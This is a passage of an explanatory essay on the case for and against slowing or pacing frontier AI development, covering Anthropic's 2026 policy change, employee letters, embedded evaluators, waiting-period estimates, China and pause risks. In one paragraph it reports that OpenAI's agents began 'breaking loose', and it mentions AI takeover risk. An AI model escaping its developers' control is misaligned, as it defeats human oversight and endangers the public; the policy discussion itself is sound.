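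Yudkowsky describes three ways this happens. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from getting it right. The people who could act may have no reliable way to tell who knows what they are talking about. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone. His most painful example concerns babies who could not digest food and had to be fed through a vein. American hospitals gave them a formula based on soybean oil, which could destroy their livers, and kept using it for years after doctors had good evidence that a fish oil version was safer.

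AI has each of these problems to some degree. The head of an AI company stands to gain enormously from success, while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe. Legislators can't easily tell a good safety argument from a bad one. And a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

Amodei has also complained that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

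This argument also counts against the critics' own remedies. A government too slow or too confused to regulate AI might also fail to enforce a ban, let alone a treaty. Critics can answer that enforcing a ban takes less judgement. Inspectors would have to find very large computing centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, but they would not have to decide whether a particular model was safe. That answer is reasonable as long as building superintelligence requires such large centres.

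### Aligned AI in a vulnerable world

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the focus on alignment misses much of the danger. In *ASI existential risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it stayed under control, because of the power it would give people. It would greatly speed up science, and a deep understanding of nature can be used for harm as well as good. Some of its discoveries might be "recipes for ruin", ways to cause a catastrophe that are cheap and simple enough for a small group to follow.

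Even if developers train their AI to refuse dangerous requests, someone else might build a similar system without those refusals, or steal one and remove them. Scientific knowledge is also hard to take back once it spreads. Nielsen also points out that alignment work makes AI more pleasant and reliable, which attracts customers and investment and speeds up the whole field.

This argument builds on Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because people had no policy of avoiding them. Nuclear weapons, for example, need scarce materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks how any city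 would have survived if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for three features of the present world: states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a black ball. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

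If Nielsen is right, solving alignment could make things worse in one respect, since it would remove a reason for companies to hold back. But his conclusion depends on attack being easier than defence. Someone trying to release an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect everyone. The defenders might have far more AI working for them, though, and Amodei argues that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Nobody can settle in general whether attack is easier, because that depends on which technologies turn out to be possible.

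As remedies, Bostrom considers surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone assembling a weapon and a world authority strong enough to make states cooperate. Many critics fear such a concentration of power. Slowing AI down would at least delay the catastrophic technologies that AI might discover, but people could still discover some without AI.

### What happened in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to pause AI development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. The company would pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do,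 and it puts the strongest protections in the second group.

Anthropic's explanation follows the reasoning in the payoff table. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some protections may be impossible for one company alone, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

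The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant. The leading team in Armstrong's model likewise uses its lead to take more care over safety. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must do at least as well before continuing. Neither situation covers a close race against careless rivals, which critics fear most.

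How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also think the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would be so burdensome. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, though they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

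Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any lab worthless. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had let people believe its promise was binding. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, so a change at Anthropic could weaken theirs too.

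In July, employees across the industry described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and by September 1,386 people had signed. Asking for the ability to slow down later is a much smaller request than asking anyone to slow down now, which probably helps explain how so many people with different views could agree on it.

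Jacob Coxon went further in posts on 8 September announcing his resignation. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He also wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

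Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, but Evan Hubinger, one of Coxon's senior colleagues, publicly agreed with him the next day and put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the company was doing what it could, but he said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

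Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he worried about later ones. He and Coxon seem to agree about most of the facts. Coxon concluded he should leave the industry, while Hubinger stayed, so a shared belief in the danger doesn't settle what a person inside a company should do about it.

Critics doubt that companies will report their own failures. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complain that OpenAI did not disclose until the end of July that its agents had begun breaking loose in May. They add that outside investigators then found the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

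The Center for AI Safety organised a statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the February change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed it. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of a shared estimate of the risk.

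### The race to the top

Amodei responds that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using the market to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

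Some evidence supports this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. Amodei admits that although the strategy works best for the company in the lead, staying in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

His September essay added a plan for slowing the whole field. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

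- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without the government's help.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

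Anthropic committed to independent evaluators straight away. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, an arrangement modelled on the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), an agreement with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. This is the clearest recent case of a race to the top, although OpenAI had its own reasons to invite outsiders in after the Hugging Face attack.

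Evaluators could also help with the problem in the payoff table, because a company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to rush. But an evaluator's report can reveal how capable the rivals are as well as how careful, and knowing rivals' capabilities makes Armstrong's race more dangerous. METR's report on how quickly Anthropic was accelerating may have reassured some people about the company's openness, but it also showed every competitor how fast Anthropic was moving.

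Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. In the passages that Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

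Amodei wants any federal law to be mostly a minimum that states are free to exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities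 of later ones.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Caution may cost a company less than the payoff table suggests, or investors may have thought the delay too small to matter.

US states have done more than the federal government so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at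 the same time. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make it harder for a company to hide a problem but do little to change the reward for rushing. A first violation of the New York law costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company it covers. The laws' main requirements are disclosure and audits, and none of them would impose anything like Amodei's waiting period.

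### How much time would this buy?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so it is fair to judge his measures by whether they would add that much time. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when superintelligence itself would arrive.

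| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all office work is | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all office work is | Lifland |
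| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Waiting periods do more because they apply to each new generation of AI models. But researchers can keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse, so the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Even the 60-day version gains only about a third of a year.

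Both sets of estimates come from one model, and Lifland says its results have wide ranges. He also thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Anthropic also wanted the delay to give it time to protect its weights and improve its alignment work, and six weeks might be enough for useful progress on both even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as before. Amodei's outline would also let an agency extend the waiting period. Still, the steps Anthropic has taken fall far short of the year or two he asked for.

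Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research is more promising than blocking a model when its safety hasn't kept up with its capabilities. Blocking requires someone to judge how dangerous the model is, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes about that. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the company cited uncertain thresholds as a reason for rewriting its policy. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks for the public.

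Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, and he also objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic draws other companies into both a race towards superintelligence and a race towards better practices, and he doesn't think the second justifies the first. He also sees less reason for Anthropic to lead, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence the others without being in front. He likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for, and so mislead other companies about what matters. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

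Häggström (2026) is angrier in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an unstoppable superintelligence, a 14-day delay for each would give humanity 84 extra days. His main objection is that Anthropic will adopt the 60- to 90-day wait only if its competitors do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others are doing. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

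Whether that would make anyone safer depends on how the danger arises. In the payoff table, the chance of catastrophe is 30% whether one developer rushes or both do, so a developer that stops alone does not reduce the risk. In Armstrong's model, the effect depends on which team drops out. With five teams that all know each other's skill, and with enmity at its maximum, the average chance of disaster stays at 83% if the leader drops out, because the new leader is on average no further ahead of the next team. It falls to 67% if the runner-up drops out, because the leader is then further ahead and can take more care. But neither calculation includes the time gained when the leader stops, or the effect on governments and rival companies if one of the most valuable companies in the world gave up its best product because it thought the product might kill everyone. Häggström is counting on those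 effects, and no company has yet tested them.

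## What do optimists say would be lost by slowing down?

Häggström wants AI companies to stop regardless of what their competitors do. Optimists reply that stopping would also harm people, such as those who die of a disease that AI would soon have cured. They also fear that slowing down would give China the lead, that a pause would never end, or that a badly designed one would make AI more dangerous. Some of these arguments work only if P(doom) is fairly low, while others should worry even someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely.

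### Cures, growth and poverty

Amodei made the most detailed hopeful case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He hoped this would make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that huge numbers of AI systems working as skilled biologists might make such discoveries ten times as fast.

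He was less sure about poverty. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year and be six times as large after a decade, but he thought corruption and other human obstacles might prevent this.

Andreessen is more confident. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can provide it forever. He also writes that slowing AI leads to deaths, and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

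There is some evidence for these hopes, on a much smaller scale. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group with the best results and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers gave secondary-school students six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and their teachers. The students' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for an education programme. But no poor country is growing by anything like 20% a year because of AI.

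These results came from AI far short of superintelligence. They are good reasons to keep using AI and to build more tools like these, but they don't show how much anyone would lose if superintelligence arrived two years later. Optimists have to forecast that loss. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost and restoring old people to youthful health. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people around the world.

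Narayanan and Kapoor would say that trials will delay a superintelligence's cures too. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He expects very effective treatments to get through trials faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Soares, Yudkowsky agrees that superintelligence could bring cures much sooner. He was an accelerationist for several years. He writes that he would accept that delay would lead to more deaths, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He calls "now or never" a false choice, since humanity could take the time to build superintelligence properly. In the meantime, sick people could benefit from gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical purposes. People who would die too soon could have their brains preserved in the hope that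 later medicine will revive them.

That last suggestion is weak comfort, because nobody has revived a preserved brain. The rest of the answer depends on P(doom). At 90%, rushing almost certainly forfeits the cures. At 10%, it leaves a 90% chance of getting them, and critics have to show that waiting would improve those odds enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait. Andreessen avoids this problem by denying the risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, another 2023 essay, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Bostrom doesn't need a low estimate, because he weighs the risk against the deaths that people alive today already face.

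### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace but also warned of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead. An authoritarian government with the most capable AI might be able to defeat any rival's army. At home, it could have police and soldiers who never refused an order, and its people might never be able to remove it. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so on this view slowing down exchanges one existential risk for another. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a full pause, and Lifland quotes him writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

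TechRadar reported the reactions in *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature with the same title as the employees' letter. President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Beijing didn't welcome the proposal either. It called the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that this and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Guo seems to have objected to the portrayal of China as a threat at least as much as to slowing down. His statement leaves open whether China would accept a deal that bound both countries equally.

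John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which rival powers started discussing limits once the danger became serious enough.

Critics reply that no country wins a race to build something no one can control, as Grace argues about companies. The strength of this reply depends on P(doom).

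Suppose the United States would be certain to build superintelligence first if it continued at full speed, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that slowing down would cut the risk from an American system to 10%, but give China an even chance of getting there first with a system that carries a 20% risk. If a good outcome under American leadership is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, continuing at full speed is worth 0.8. Slowing down is worth 0.45, plus 0.4 times the value of a good outcome under Chinese leadership. It is the better choice only if that outcome is worth more than 0.875, nearly as much as a good outcome under American leadership.

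If the original risk is 60%, a Chinese-led future has to be worth only 0.25 for slowing down to be better. If the risk is above two-thirds, slowing down is better even if a Chinese-led future would be no better than extinction. Different assumptions would move these cut-offs, but the China argument gets weaker as P(doom) rises, as long as slowing down makes the American system safer and the Chinese system is no riskier than the American one is now. Someone with a high P(doom) could still accept the argument if they thought China would build a far more dangerous system.

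The example also assumes that the United States would lose much of its lead by slowing down. Whether it would depends on how far behind China is. In a November 2026 forum post, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued that American labs could slow down for a month or so without losing the lead. One reply compared models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162. The first American model to exceed that score had come out six months earlier, on 23 April.

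A six-month lead would be enough for the 60-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock expect to delay superintelligence by 126 days, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The comparison covers only released models, though, and the gap could grow or shrink before anyone is close to superintelligence. Still, on this evidence, the China argument seems much stronger against a long American pause than against the modest measures Anthropic has proposed so far. A long slowdown would probably need China's agreement, which is why Lifland considers negotiating one so important.

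### Would a pause become an AI winter?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could mean that superintelligence is never built. Wolajacy considers this worse than even a moderate existential risk, and changes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

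One argument against a pause, made by wolajacy, is that it would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse. The argument starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power and data. If that is right, growing investment and Moore's law, which is the long-run tendency of chips to get better and cheaper, are the only two basic forces driving progress. Investment matters most in the short run, and wolajacy points to a chart on which the apparently exponential progress of recent years disappears after adjusting for spending. But investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment, and investors scare easily. If a pause drove them away, restarting would be hard, and until investment recovered, only Moore's law would move AI forward.

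Besides money and chips, AI progress depends on researchers finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. METR likewise found that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Someone defending wolajacy could answer that investors also pay for the researchers and their experiments, so this progress would slow too if investors left.

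The claim about nervous markets has more support. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei's second essay. But they rose when he announced the training delay, so investors evidently didn't see it as the start of an AI winter. Still, a six-week delay at one company is a very mild test of what a general halt would do.

A pause in building more capable models also need not leave the hardware idle. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, with independent auditors checking the figures, and then to move much of it away from making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which work on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share for serving customers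 rises from 19% to 51%. The company would have more than two and a half times as much computing power to sell. Investors who had bet on superintelligence might still be disappointed, but the company would have far more to offer them than if it had closed its data centres.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the worry that AI development would never restart after a pause is "kind of crazy". She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI is supposed to be.

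History gives some support to both. AI research recovered from winters in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Nuclear power is a better example for wolajacy, since many countries almost stopped building reactors for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But demand for electricity from data centres has recently led companies to try to restart closed plants, as Grace would expect once the benefit is large enough. These precedents make a long delay plausible, but they give much less reason to expect that superintelligence would never be built, which is the outcome wolajacy compares with existential risk.

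wolajacy doesn't need a low P(doom), but the argument does need one below some moderate level. For anyone who thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, an AI winter would be good news.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. A ban might drive AI development underground, or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If it exempted national security, work would move from civilian labs to the military. Bostrom fears this would mean more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and less competent work on alignment, and might make it easier for a small group to seize power. A treaty creates another prisoner's dilemma, because each country could gain by cheating in secret, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Even a campaign for a pause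 might intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to AI's strategic importance.

Other harms would build up while the pause lasted. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained frontier models, creating what researchers call an overhang. AI could then leap ahead when the pause ended, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. In an extreme case, dangerous models would by then run on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control. The world would also be exposed for longer to harm from existing AI, and to dangers unrelated to AI that more advanced systems could have helped prevent. If a pause caused a recession, Bostrom expects people to see the world more as a fight over limited resources, which would increase conflict.

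Opponents of a pause can worry about an overhang or an AI winter, but they can't count the full harm of both, because the two are hard to combine into one prediction. If investment collapses, chip makers lose many of their best customers and hardware improves more slowly, so the overhang is smaller. If investors keep paying for better chips, there may be a large overhang but little loss of momentum.

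Bostrom worries that legislators might respond to calls for a pause with rules that require a lot of paperwork but do little to improve safety. He also worries that a pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it would help. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to them. He thinks some campaigners might turn to extremism or violence, and the subject could become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies might also unite defensively, play down the risk and sideline their safety researchers.

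The last few years have weakened some of the optimists' case. The labs ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, but the heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in 2026. The essay *AI pause: the case for ASAP* also disputes the worry about pausing too early. It argues that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time, and that a successful pause now would make a later one much more likely.

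Bostrom also worries about what could happen if a pause succeeded. Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce it and become more totalitarian. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who balks at getting into cold water. Each time the launch date for superintelligence arrived, the people in charge might think "not today". If they were always fairly young and healthy, they would always have a personal reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, so he worries about this mainly if one company, country or international body controls the decision.

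These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are now only a few months apart. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but it would carry more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. A strictly verified international ban would leave less room for secret military projects, but it would be the hardest to lift. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

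Most of these arguments do not depend on a low P(doom), because their premise is that a bad pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who puts the risk at 80% has even more reason to avoid a pause that moves AI development into secret military programmes. Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also lists several objections to slowing down that apply even if the danger is real, including that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous systems arrive. The fear of a permanent ban does depend on P(doom), because if the risk is high enough, a world that never builds superintelligence is better than one that builds it soon.

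Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports a global pause, opposes seeking it through "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), which is roughly what Häggström recommends. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if a careful company stops alone and the race continues, it gives up a lead it could have used for alignment at the last moment, when its researchers could work with systems on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this last-minute plan dangerous, but thinks people need it as a backup in case a global pause never comes.

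Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied three days later that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a company stops work on more capable models, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company could keep part of its lead if it ended the pause early enough. Irving admits that evidence of whether the pause was influencing others would be ambiguous, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. With leads of only a few months, a company would have very little time to decide.

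### Why an accelerationist might want pacing

Some people who want AI's benefits quickly think they should support a slower pace at the frontier. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a saying from military training, meaning that people who rush make mistakes and take longer.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take seriously what could be lost by slowing down, including new cures and abundant robotic labour. But in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, they argue that temporarily limiting how far companies automate AI research need not slow innovation overall. The people and computing power this frees up could go towards spreading AI through the rest of the economy and building specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.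 Some could go towards safety problems whose solutions would allow faster progress later.

They also fear that if AI research sped up dramatically and frightened the public, and nobody had prepared, a government might impose a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind. These optimists would rather decide in advance which kinds of automated research are risky enough to limit, and set thresholds for acting. This reasoning doesn't depend on a high P(doom), because an accident far short of extinction could provoke a crackdown.

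Optimists and advocates of slowing down may disagree less about speed than the public argument suggests. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' letter want AI to go fast, but the progress they imagine is "not all that fast" by the standards of people who expect recursive self-improvement. Someone who wants ten years of rapid medical progress could support a limit that applied only if AI began making decades of progress in months.

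But it will be hard to turn this into policy. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing because it lets people speed up when security and resilience are good enough and slow down when they aren't. Yet he says no one knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Larsen and Dean, who have one of the more concrete plans, estimate that limiting work on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more lasting. Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead over China to gain more time for managing the risks, but this could require American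 companies to keep doing some of the research that pacing is supposed to limit.

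## How large a risk of extinction could greater wealth justify?

Many optimists would accept some risk of catastrophe for the sake of cures and faster growth, but few say how much. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined the Faust parameter as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. (Faust is the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge.) Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

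He didn't calculate this figure. He wanted AI development to continue mainly out of curiosity, hoping that a later model might explain what came before the Big Bang, or how gravity fits with quantum theory. He was also gloomy about a future without AI, because of climate change, war and the weakness of liberal democracy, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. Häggström thinks the 2% comes from this second reason. If so, the figure depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI.

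Some readers mistook the 2%, the highest risk Aaronson would accept, for a forecast. Two weeks later he did give a forecast, which was also about 2%. He still favoured going ahead, with "extreme caution", because he thought AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later joked about his method, which was to take the geometric mean of the 50% that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might. One reader had already objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%. Anyone who agrees with that reader should want to stop, even if they would accept as much risk as Aaronson would.

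### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth. He imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) grow at a rate *g* while it is running. Each year it runs also carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it before switching it off. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

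If consumption starts at *c*₀, it ends at *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−*δT*). Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. Jones then looks for the *T* that makes this as large as possible:

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Running the AI slightly longer adds well-being at the rate *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also loses well-being at the rate *δ* × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

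*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate (how much less a planner cares about later years) both cancel out, because each scales the gain and the loss equally.

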